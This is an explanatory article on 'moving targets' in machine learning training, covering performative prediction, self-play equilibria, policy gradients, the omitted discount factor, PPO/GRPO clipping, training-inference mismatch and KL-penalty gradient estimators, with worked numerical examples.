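# Moving targets in reinforcement learning, self-play and adversarial training

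## What does it mean for a training target to move?

In machine learning, training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the model does better by some measure. In the simplest kind of training, the measure stays the same throughout. In several kinds now widely used, it changes, or at least seems to. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions, self-play trains a game player against current or past copies of itself, and adversarial training pits a model against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Researchers often say that a model in these settings chases a moving target, though the phrase covers situations that differ a good deal mathematically.

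### A target that stays put

A supervised model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the model's answers are far from the right ones, and average it over the examples. Once the examples are fixed, this average depends only on the model's parameters, collectively called θ, so it is a function L(θ).

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its guess at how many minutes late a bus will be, and the record holds two days, one with a delay of 2 minutes and one with a delay of 4. With the squared error as the loss,

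L(θ) = ½[(θ − 2)² + (θ − 4)²] = (θ − 3)² + 1.

Gradient descent lowers L by taking small steps against its slope. The rule is θ_new = θ − η·L′(θ), where η is the step size and L′(θ) = 2(θ − 3) is the slope. Starting from θ = 0 with η = 0.1, the guess moves to 0.6 and then to 1.08, while the loss falls from 10 to 6.76 to about 4.69. The guess settles near 3, where the slope is zero and the loss is 1.

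A large network instead has billions of parameters, and its gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples, so a single step may raise L by chance, and too large a step can overshoot. L itself does not change in either case. Gradient descent on a fixed function like this is guaranteed, under broad conditions, to converge to a local minimum, a point that no small change improves on. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) describes this guarantee as the foundation of deep learning.

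L is a fixed objective, meaning a function of the trained parameters that does not change during training and can be used to judge progress. Anyone can rank two snapshots of the bus model, taken a month apart, by computing L for each. This depends on an easily overlooked assumption about where the data comes from. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes the source of the data in supervised learning as "fixed and external" to the prediction problem.

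### When the data depend on the parameters

A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts. If a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers take it, and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives this as one of several examples of predictions that alter what they predict, along with stock prices and crime forecasts that steer police patrols. In these cases, the loss is an average over a data distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's parameters θ. Changing θ therefore changes both the model's error on each example and which examples turn up.

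In reinforcement learning this double dependence is the normal state of affairs. An agent (the field's word for the learner) observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy, written π_θ(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

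G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if reached in 15 steps and 0.84 if reached in 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. The agent's task is to maximise the expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices.

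Training is on-policy when the current policy generated the data. A chess policy that always opens with the king's pawn gathers no experience of queen's pawn openings. If an update changes its first move, the next batch of games contains different positions, and the loss is computed on those. This change in the data does not by itself show whether the training objective is still a fixed function of θ.

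### When the loss depends on another learner

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example here. Two players show one of three shapes at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, and two equal shapes draw. With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the row player's payoffs are these:

| | Opponent shows rock | Opponent shows paper | Opponent shows scissors |
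|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The opponent's payoff is always the same number with the sign reversed, so the two payoffs add up to zero and the game is called zero-sum. A single round has no states to distinguish, so a policy (called a strategy in game theory) is three probabilities, and the return is the single payoff.

Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. *Reinforcement Learning* takes the case of an opponent who has played rock 60% of the time. If the other 40% is split equally between paper and scissors, rock earns 0, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4. The best response, the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent, is therefore to play paper every time.

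If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment and the player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, as *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (2024) explains. If the opponent also learns, the problem changes whenever the opponent's strategy does. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. One shows a preference for paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first adapts to that, and this may continue. A player who always shows paper earns +1 a round against an opponent who always shows rock, but −1 a round once that opponent switches to scissors, even though the player's own parameters have not changed.

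The payoff table stays the same, so each player's payoff is a fixed function of both strategies. But as a function of one player's strategy alone, the payoff changes when the other player's strategy changes. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with many agents, notes that researchers call this the moving target problem. The paper also traces a difficulty about goals to the same source. Reinforcement learning presupposes what Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the reward hypothesis, roughly that any goal can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. The paper argues that this hypothesis needs extending when there are several learners, because one agent's gain may be another's loss and the goal of the whole system is not the goal of any single member.

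A different sort of target is the Nash equilibrium from game theory, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each shape with probability 1/3. Every shape then has an expected payoff of 0 against the opponent's mixture, so neither player can gain by switching.

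There is no other equilibrium. The three averages s − p, r − s and p − r add up to zero, so unless r, p and s are all equal, at least one of the averages is positive. A best-responding opponent therefore wins on average against any uneven mixture, by an amount that game theorists call the mixture's exploitability. The player using the uneven mixture could stop losing by switching to equal thirds. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so an uneven mixture cannot be part of one.

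### When the developers change the loss

The target can also move because someone changes the loss. If the guess in the late bus example has settled at 3, and the bus company then decides that the day with the four-minute delay should count three times as much as the other, the new loss is ¼(θ − 2)² + ¾(θ − 4)². Its lowest point is at 3.5, so the guess starts to move again.

Developers of large language models make changes of this kind on a schedule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that learned mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their loss also included a term for multi-token prediction, which rewards predicting further ahead. The developers gave this term a weight of 0.3 for most of training and lowered it to 0.1 when they began to reduce the step size.

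For example, if the main loss is 2.0 and the extra term is 3.0, the total is 2.9 under the old weight of 0.3 and 2.3 under the new weight of 0.1. The total falls only because the weight changed. The reduction in step size, by contrast, changes how far each update goes but not the loss function.

These changes can all happen at once. A game-playing agent trained through self-play generates its own data and faces an opponent that changes as the agent does, and its developers may also be adjusting the reward.

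### Four possible answers

Whether a training process has a fixed objective depends on what kind of objective one can find in it, and the possibilities range from strong to weak.

The strongest is a potential function, a single function whose gradient equals the update direction everywhere (with a minus sign if the updates lower it). In supervised learning, the loss L is the potential. Several learners can also have a potential. If two players share a loss, for instance, their separate updates together amount to descent on that loss. Game theorists call any game with a potential a potential game, and some examples are less obvious than this one.

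Some processes have no potential but do have a Lyapunov function, a function that never increases along the process's path. Water running down a drain is similar, since it circles while it sinks. For example, if two parameters x and y have the update direction (−x − y, x − y) and the step size is 0.1, every update multiplies x² + y² by 0.82, so the squared distance from the origin always falls.

Yet this is not the direction of steepest descent for any function. The updates point inward and also around the origin, always in the same rotational direction. A function whose steepest descent followed them would have to decrease all the way around a circle centered on the origin and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

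A Lyapunov function must never increase along the path of the process, so even a constant such as 7 qualifies, although it measures nothing. A Lyapunov function is informative when it falls, and it is strict if it falls everywhere except at rest points, where the process has stopped. A potential is a strict Lyapunov function for its own descent if the steps are small enough. But a process can have a strict Lyapunov function without being descent on any potential, as the spiral shows.

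Other processes may offer neither of these but still have a solution concept, which is a condition, such as being a Nash equilibrium, that defines which end states count as solutions but not how to reach them. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone can check whether two strategies meet this condition. But if both players start with rock and each switches every round to the best response to the other's last choice, both move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. They never reach the equilibrium, in which each player chooses the three moves with equal probability. Gradient updates can cycle in a similar way when the learners' interests conflict, a pattern known as rotational dynamics.

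There may also be more than one condition to choose from. Letcher and colleagues list at least two for learners with smooth losses: local Nash equilibria, where no player gains by a small change of its own, and the stable rest points of the joint updates. They also note that, in practice, having no single objective leaves no general way to measure progress. In their example, the generative adversarial network, one network produces images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and the two losses are poor measures of image quality.

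Finally, there may be none of these. For example, developers might rewrite the reward whenever they dislike the latest outputs, with no rule for the revisions and no description of the model they would be content with. Each stretch of training between two revisions may have its own objective, but there is no common standard for comparing the beginning of training with the end.

When people say that a process pursues a goal, they usually mean that it tends towards something, and a potential or a strict Lyapunov function is an obvious candidate. Some processes have only a condition on end states, which they may never meet, and others lack even that. We need some other reason to say that these processes have a goal.

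## Does a loss computed on the policy's own data define a fixed objective?

In on-policy reinforcement learning, each policy update changes the data used to compute the next loss. The objective, the expected return J(θ), is still a fixed function of the policy's parameters θ as long as the environment and the reward stay the same. Running the same policy a year later would then give the same average return, apart from chance. *Policy Gradient Methods*, by Peters and Bagnell, places policy gradient methods among the techniques that maximise the expected return within a fixed class of policies.

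The difficulty is finding the gradient of J. In the bus example, θ appeared inside each day's error, so the gradient of the average loss was the average of the daily gradients. But the return of a recorded chess game is a number that doesn't contain the policy's parameters. The parameters affect J only by changing how likely each game is.

### The policy gradient

Take a task with a single action, where action a earns the reward R(a). The expected return is J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a)·R(a), summed over the actions, and its gradient is

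∇J(θ) = Σ R(a)·∇π_θ(a).

This is a sum over all possible actions, including ones the policy has never tried. To turn it into something that a learner can estimate from its own experience, we can use the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ln π = ∇π/π, which rearranges to ∇π = π·∇ln π. Statisticians call ∇ln π the score, and the rearranged rule is the score-function identity. Substituting it gives

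∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a)·R(a)·∇ln π_θ(a).

Each action is now weighted by its probability, so the right-hand side is an average over the actions the policy takes. The learner can estimate it by acting many times, multiplying each reward by the score of the action that produced it, and averaging the results.

The same method works for longer episodes. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't depend on θ. The gradient of the expected return is then the average of G·Σ ∇ln π_θ(a|s), where G is the return of the whole episode and the sum runs over its steps. The environment's probabilities don't appear in this expression, so the learner needs no model of the environment.

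Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the result its best-known form, the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a)·∇π_θ(a|s).

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The formula needs no derivative of d, even though changing θ also changes which states the policy visits, because Q already counts the later consequences of each action and the sum over states adds up the effects of changing the policy at every step. The paper used this form to prove that one version of the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

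### Why the reported loss can rise as the policy improves

Machine learning software computes gradients automatically by differentiating an expression that the programmer supplies. Programmers therefore give it a surrogate loss, which has the gradient they want, but its value need not measure performance. For the policy gradient, the surrogate is minus the average of reward times ln π_θ(a) over a batch of recorded actions, with the batch held fixed during differentiation. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimization in its Spinning Up course, warns that this is "not a loss function in the typical sense". The first reason it gives is that the data distribution depends on the parameters.

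A two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, illustrates the difference. The left machine always pays 1 and the right always pays 0. The policy chooses left with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The expected return is J = p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p).

If the policy chose left with probability p_old when it gathered the data, the surrogate is on average

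S(θ) = −p_old·ln p(θ).

The surrogate's slope is −p_old·(1 − p(θ)). At the parameters that produced the data, p(θ) equals p_old, so the slope is −p(1 − p), the negative of J's slope. A small step that lowers the surrogate therefore raises J.

On the policy's own data, the surrogate loss is −p ln p. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the policy's expected reward increases fivefold, but the loss also rises, from 0.230 to 0.347. The loss peaks near p = 0.37 and approaches 0 as p approaches either 0 or 1, so an almost useless policy can have nearly the same loss as a perfect one.

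For example, one update of θ with step size 1 raises p from 0.1 to 0.108. On the old data, the surrogate falls from 0.230 to 0.222. It then rises to 0.241 on data collected with the new policy, because that policy chooses the paying machine slightly more often.

The loss also varies by chance. At p = 0.5, a batch of ten pulls might include four on the left or six. The loss is 0.277 with four and 0.416 with six, so the luckier batch looks worse. The slopes are −0.2 and −0.3, which average to the correct −0.25.

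Although −p ln p is also a fixed function of θ, it is not the objective that training descends, because the surrogate's gradient treats p_old as a constant. A learner that descended −p ln p from p = 0.1 would lower p further and end up always choosing the machine that pays nothing.

The surrogate also matches J only near the current policy. If the right machine pays 0.5 instead of 0 and p_old is 0.1, the surrogate is lowest at p = 0.18, whereas J is highest at p = 1. A learner that completely minimised the surrogate on one batch would end up far from the best policy. Average return is the quantity to watch during training, since the surrogate only provides a direction for the update.

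### The same problem outside reinforcement learning

The theory of performative prediction covers any model whose use changes its data, such as the traffic forecast that fills an empty road. Its central quantity is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one data point and D(θ) is the distribution that results from using the model with parameters θ. This is a fixed function of θ on one condition, which *Performative Prediction* states explicitly: deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. The data may move as much as they like, provided that the rule connecting them to the model does not.

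Because θ now appears in two places, the gradient has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) + average of ℓ(z; θ)·∇ln p_θ(z),

where p_θ(z) is the probability (or density) of z under D(θ). The first term, the error part, takes the data as they stand, and the second, the data part, accounts for the change in the data.

In ordinary supervised learning, the data part is zero. In reinforcement learning, if z is a whole episode and the loss is minus its return, θ does not appear in ℓ, so the error part is zero and the whole gradient comes from the data part. The policy gradient is then a special case of this formula, and *Performative Prediction* notes that reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of its theory. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, make the same connection by suggesting that the data part be estimated in the style of REINFORCE, an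 early policy gradient algorithm.

Many real systems fall between these extremes, and their developers commonly follow only the error part. They deploy a model, collect new data, retrain as if the data were fixed, and repeat.

### Where retraining ends up

Suppose a market trader bakes θ trays of bread at a cost of θ²/2 and sells each tray at a price z. The loss is cost minus revenue, θ²/2 − zθ. A well-stocked stall attracts more buyers, so the average price is 1 + 0.25θ. Substituting this price gives

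PR(θ) = θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ.

The lowest point is at θ = 2, where the risk is −1, meaning a profit of 1. This is the performative optimum.

A trader who retrains takes last week's average price as given. At a fixed price z, the best output is θ = z, so each week's output is 1 plus 0.25 times the previous week's output. The table shows two such traders, one starting with no bread and one starting at the optimum.

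| Week | Output, starting at 0 | Profit | Output, starting at 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 1.5 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.859 | 1.375 | 0.902 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 0.882 | 1.344 | 0.892 |

Both approach θ = 4/3, where the risk is −0.889. *Performative Prediction* calls such a point performatively stable because the model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. The trader who began at the optimum earned less profit each week while approaching this point, so the performative risk is not even a Lyapunov function for retraining.

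Small gradient steps on the error part alone converge to the same point. The error part, 0.75θ − 1, is the gradient of 0.375θ² − θ, which has its minimum at 4/3. This process therefore has a potential, but it is not the performative risk. The gradient of the performative risk also includes the data part, −0.25θ, so it equals 0.5θ − 1, which is zero at 2.

A stable model can give more accurate probabilities than the optimal one. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of forecasting a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. With a basic bias of 0.2 and a response of 0.2, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads in one of the two situations it faces, which matches the true frequency. The optimal model forecasts 83%, while the true frequency is only 77%. Yet the optimal model does better on the stated objective, with an average squared error of 0.183 against 0.188, because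 its more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable. Someone who wants probabilities that match the true frequencies might reasonably prefer the stable model.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges under certain conditions on the loss and the data distribution. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least some γ > 0 (strong convexity), and its gradient must change by at most β per unit change in the data or the parameters (smoothness). The data distribution must move by at most ε per unit change in the parameters, measured by how far probability has to travel. If ε < γ/β, there is a unique stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the trader, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each week, as the table shows.

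Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever because no stable point exists. The performative risk still has a minimum at ½, so a fixed objective can have a solution even when the usual training procedure cannot converge.

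Izzo and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on the training procedure. The loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the mean of z is a₁θ + a₀. If a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, complete retraining jumps between 1 and −1. Gradient steps on the error part, if they converge, settle at θ = −0.5, while the optimum is θ = −0.25. The risk at −0.5 is 0, the same as at θ = 0, compared with −0.125 at the optimum.

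A further theorem from *Performative Prediction* bounds the distance between stable points and optima by 2L_zε/γ, where L_z measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that L_z is often so large that the bound excludes nothing. They also construct examples in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. If the trader's average price were 0.75θ, for instance, the risk would be −0.25θ², so producing more would always increase profit. All the conditions for convergence would hold, but retraining would multiply output by 0.75 each week and converge to zero, where profit is lowest. Miller and colleagues show that, under an additional condition on how the data respond to the model, ε ≤ γ/(2β) guarantees that the performative risk is convex, which rules out such peaks. When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β,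 retraining can converge reliably to a bad answer.

There is less experimental evidence than theory. *Performative Prediction* simulated a bank scoring 18,357 loan applicants, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to converge when they responded strongly. The applicants' records were real, but the researchers wrote the rule for their responses. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no study that has built a dataset by deploying a series of models and recording how the world reacted to each. The results therefore show what can happen under given responses, but are much weaker evidence of how often real populations respond that way.

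### Several parameters and the missing potential

With one parameter, retraining by small steps had a potential, though the wrong one. With several parameters it may have none. Let θ be a list of parameters, let the loss be ½|θ|² − z·θ, and let z have mean μ + Eθ, where the matrix E records how each parameter shifts each component of the data. The error part of the gradient is

θ − μ − Eθ.

The update is the gradient of some function only if its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to each parameter, is symmetric. This is because differentiating a function with smooth gradients by x and then y gives the same result as differentiating by y and then x. Here the Jacobian is I − E, where I is the identity matrix. When E is asymmetric, so is the Jacobian, and the update is not the gradient of any function.

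The performative risk is ½|θ|² − μ·θ − θᵀEθ, and its full gradient is θ − μ − (E + Eᵀ)θ, where Eᵀ is E with rows and columns exchanged. The Jacobian is now I − E − Eᵀ, which is symmetric for every E, so including the data part of the gradient restores the potential.

For example, suppose there are two parameters, x and y, μ is zero, and the mean of z is (−y, x). The performative risk is then ½(x² + y²), and descending its full gradient leads straight to the origin. The error part alone gives the update direction (−x − y, x − y), which is the spiral from the earlier example of a process with a Lyapunov function but no potential. Complete retraining never converges, because each round moves (x, y) to (−y, x), a quarter turn around the origin.

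In this case the spiral ends at the optimum. If μ is (1, 0) instead, the spiral ends at (½, ½), where the risk is −0.25, but the optimum is at (1, 0), where the risk is −0.5. A learner that follows the error part will leave the optimum even if it starts there.

A moving loss can therefore have a fixed objective, but training follows that objective only if the update accounts for how the data depend on the parameters.

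### What it takes to follow the true gradient

To account for that dependence, Izzo and colleagues compare data from past deployments to estimate how the distribution shifts with θ, then add the estimated data part to each update. Their method needs at least as many past deployments as there are parameters. That is feasible for a small model but not for a network with billions of parameters, unless people respond to only a few features of its behaviour. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates both parts from samples at each step.

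*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) compares the score-function gradient estimator with one that models how each data point moves and differentiates through that movement. For data that shift by an amount proportional to θ, the score-function estimate has extra variance and becomes less reliable when the shift is strong.

Performative risk can be difficult even to measure. A navigation company might test a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse the worst case, in which the test drivers' reactions make the forecasts come true while the wider population's reactions make them false. The sample then gives a misleading estimate of the objective, even though the objective is fixed.

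The response itself may not stay fixed either. Borrowers may take years to adapt to a bank's new rules, so today's applicants still reflect last year's model. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that researchers handle this by imagining that the bank keeps one model until the population settles, and measuring the loss then. If the population always settles to the same state for a given model, this long-run loss is again a fixed function of θ. There may be no such function if the population's habits drift for reasons unrelated to the model.

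A reinforcement learner has an advantage over the bank because its parameters affect the data through the policy's action probabilities, which it can compute and differentiate exactly. The unknown environment dynamics don't depend on those parameters, so they drop out of the score, which is the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability. On-policy training can therefore estimate the true gradient of J from a single policy's data, although many algorithms used in practice depart from that gradient.

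## Do the updates used in practice follow the gradient of the stated objective?

Often they don't. The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of the expected discounted return, but most popular algorithms leave out part of the formula, and developers of language models make further changes. Some of the resulting updates follow the gradient of a different function, and others don't follow the gradient of any function.

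### The missing discount factor

Written as a sum over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of an episode, the true gradient is

∇J(θ) = average of Σ γᵗ·Q(s, a)·∇ln π_θ(a|s).

The discount factor γ appears twice in the policy gradient. Q(s, a) discounts the rewards that follow an action, and an outer factor γᵗ shrinks the contribution of actions taken late in the episode. With γ = 0.99, the outer factor is about 0.007 at step 500, so a learner that kept it would hardly adjust its behaviour in late states. Most implementations drop the outer factor and keep the discounting inside Q.

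*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) proves that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. The October 2026 revision of the paper keeps this result. The proof uses the same symmetry test that the error part of the performative gradient failed. If the update F were a gradient, differentiating its first component by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating its second component by θ₁.

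Their counterexample has two states. In the first, the agent continues with probability s(θ₁), where s is the sigmoid function, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability s(θ₂) and otherwise earns nothing. The expected discounted return is γ·s(θ₁)·s(θ₂), so both components of its gradient contain γ. The second state comes at t = 1, so dropping the outer factor removes γ from the second component only:

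F₁ = γ·s′(θ₁)·s(θ₂)

F₂ = s(θ₁)·s′(θ₂).

Differentiating F₁ with respect to θ₂ gives γ·s′(θ₁)·s′(θ₂), and differentiating F₂ with respect to θ₁ gives s′(θ₁)·s′(θ₂). The two derivatives differ by (1 − γ)·s′(θ₁)·s′(θ₂), which is positive whenever γ is below 1.

Integrating a gradient along a path gives the change in its function between the endpoints, so two paths between the same points must give the same total. When γ = 0.5 and both probabilities go from 0.2 to 0.8, integrating F gives 0.54 if the first probability rises before the second, and 0.36 if the second rises first. F is therefore not the gradient of any function.

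This is harmless here. F is the gradient of U = s(θ₁)·s(θ₂) with its first component multiplied by γ, where U is the undiscounted return and also the discounted return divided by γ. If γ is above 0, both components keep their signs, so every small enough step raises U. The update has no potential, but −U is a strict Lyapunov function for it. The same reasoning applies to any task in which each state has its own parameters, because the missing factor then affects only how fast each state's parameters move.

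### A gradient that leads to the worst policy

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state. Another counterexample by Nota and Thomas takes this to the extreme, with a single parameter θ that sets the probability p = s(θ) of choosing action a₁ over a₂ in every state. In the first state, a₁ gives a reward of +1 and a₂ gives −1. In the second, a₁ gives −2 followed by +100, while a₂ gives +2 followed by −100. Always choosing a₁ is best.

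With γ = 0, the discounted return counts only the first reward. It equals 2p − 1, and its gradient is 2p(1 − p), so the correct update would raise p. Without the outer discount factor, the second state also contributes −4p(1 − p), because Q still ignores the later rewards of +100 and −100. The total is −2p(1 − p), the negative of the true gradient. The agent ends up choosing a₂ every time, which gives a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, both the lowest possible.

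Yet this update is a gradient, because with one parameter any continuous update is the gradient of some function, in this case −2p. An update can therefore be a gradient without serving the stated objective, and the two-state example shows that the reverse is also possible. A discount factor of 0 is unrealistic, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist with factors of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

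They also derived a formula that explains the failure. The shortened update is a weighted sum of the gradients of each state's value, where the weights depend on how often the policy visits each state. The update leaves out the effect of θ on those weights. The trader who retrained on last week's bread price left out the same kind of effect.

To see how widely researchers understood this, Nota and Thomas examined the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight algorithms omitted the outer factor, but only one paper mentioned the omission. The A3C and ACKTR papers made false claims about the gradient, and the SAC paper overstated the case for reading the update as maximising average reward. Three more contained statements that Nota and Thomas considered misleading. The sample is small and limited to deep reinforcement learning,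 but choosing papers by library kept Nota and Thomas from picking the worst cases.

The theorem is narrower than the survey because it concerns an update computed from the current policy's own episodes with exact values of Q, while several of the eight surveyed algorithms reuse old data or add other terms. Methods without the outer factor have also worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open why.

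### Temporal-difference learning

Many policy gradient algorithms update before the whole return is known, using a second function, V(s), trained to predict the return from each state. This function is often trained by temporal-difference learning, which moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′) after a step from s to s′ with reward r. The target contains the learner's own estimate, V(s′), but the update treats the target as a constant.

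Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, B ends the episode with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. If the current estimates of the values of A and B are a and b, the update direction is (0.9b − a, 1 − b). The first component changes with b at a rate of 0.9, but the second doesn't change with a, so the update fails the symmetry test. Even so, b approaches its correct value of 1, a then approaches its correct value of 0.9, and with small steps the squared distance from these values always falls.

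Nota and Thomas cite a more general guarantee. If V is linear in its parameters and the data come from the policy being evaluated, temporal-difference learning converges under standard conditions, and its final error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the features allow.

Whether the updates converge can depend on where the data comes from. Let V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w with all rewards zero, so the right answer is w = 0. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, training only on the step from A to B multiplies w by 1.08 each time, so any nonzero w grows without limit. An on-policy learner also trains on the step from B that ends the episode, and the two updates together multiply w by 0.68, so w shrinks toward 0. Nota and Thomas note that the method can diverge when V is nonlinear, such as a neural network.

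### Clipped losses for language models

Developers of language models usually generate a large batch of responses and take several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compensates with the ratio ρ = π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s) and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A).

The advantage A measures how much better an action did than expected, and clip keeps the ratio within ε of 1. This removes the incentive to push the ratio outside that range, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. GRPO, a widely used variant, estimates A by sampling several responses to one question and subtracting their average reward from each response's reward. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open language model, has no discount factor, so it doesn't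 have the problem that Nota and Thomas found.

In the two-slot-machine example, the left machine pays 1, the right pays 0, and the old policy chose left with probability 0.1. If we use the reward itself as A, the average of ρA is p, the new policy's probability of choosing left, which is also its true expected return. With ε = 0.2, clipping changes this average to the smaller of p and 0.12, so the surrogate is flat above p = 0.12 even though the return keeps rising. If p has reached 0.12 by the next batch, the limit rises to 0.144. Each batch therefore has its own fixed surrogate with its own gradient, which in this example points towards a higher return wherever it isn't zero.

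The unbiased correction for a token multiplies the ratios of all tokens in the response up to that point, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but PPO and GRPO use only the token's own ratio. Developers accept this biased update because the unbiased one would be too erratic. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few such responses would dominate the batch.

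### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even a batch from the current policy may not be truly on-policy. Large training systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Because computer arithmetic rounds its results, two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can give different probabilities for the same token, even with the same parameters.

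*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of this mismatch by building an inference engine that matches the trainer exactly. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with a standard engine, its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With the matching engine, it reached 0.534. In the first ten steps of training a smaller model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way (for instance, falling after a better-than-average response) when the inference engine didn't match the trainer, compared with none when it did.

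It may be more exact to say that the mismatch changes the update, although the paper concludes that it changes the objective. If the inference engine rounds consistently, the expected return of the policy it runs is still a function of θ. But the trainer combines responses sampled from the engine's probabilities with the gradient of its own probabilities, and the result need not be the gradient of the expected return under either set.

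An obvious remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that this removes the bias at each token but can make the estimate much noisier. For one model they measured, their upper bound on the squared error was over twenty times as large with the exact correction as without it. They therefore cap the ratio, which brings back some bias.

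The best remedy also seems to depend on the cause. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which one correction did best when the sampler's parameters were rounded off but fell behind when they were out of date. DeepSeek's model activates only some of its subnetworks for each token, and its developers also reduce the disagreement directly by making the trainer use the same subnetworks as the sampler, which they found crucial for stability.

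### The gradient of a penalty

Developers often want a model to earn more reward without drifting far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They state the objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = average of ln(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π_θ.

This penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. No one can sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from samples. With u = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y), three common estimators are

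k₁ = −ln u, k₂ = ½(ln u)², k₃ = u − 1 − ln u.

On average, k₁ and k₃ equal the divergence, and k₃ usually varies less from sample to sample. Many developers put k₃ in the loss and let the software differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this gives the wrong gradient, because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed even though their probabilities depend on θ. Differentiating k₁ gives zero on average, so there is no penalty. Differentiating k₃ gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which reverses the order of the two models. Only k₂ gives the right gradient, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reports the same three results.

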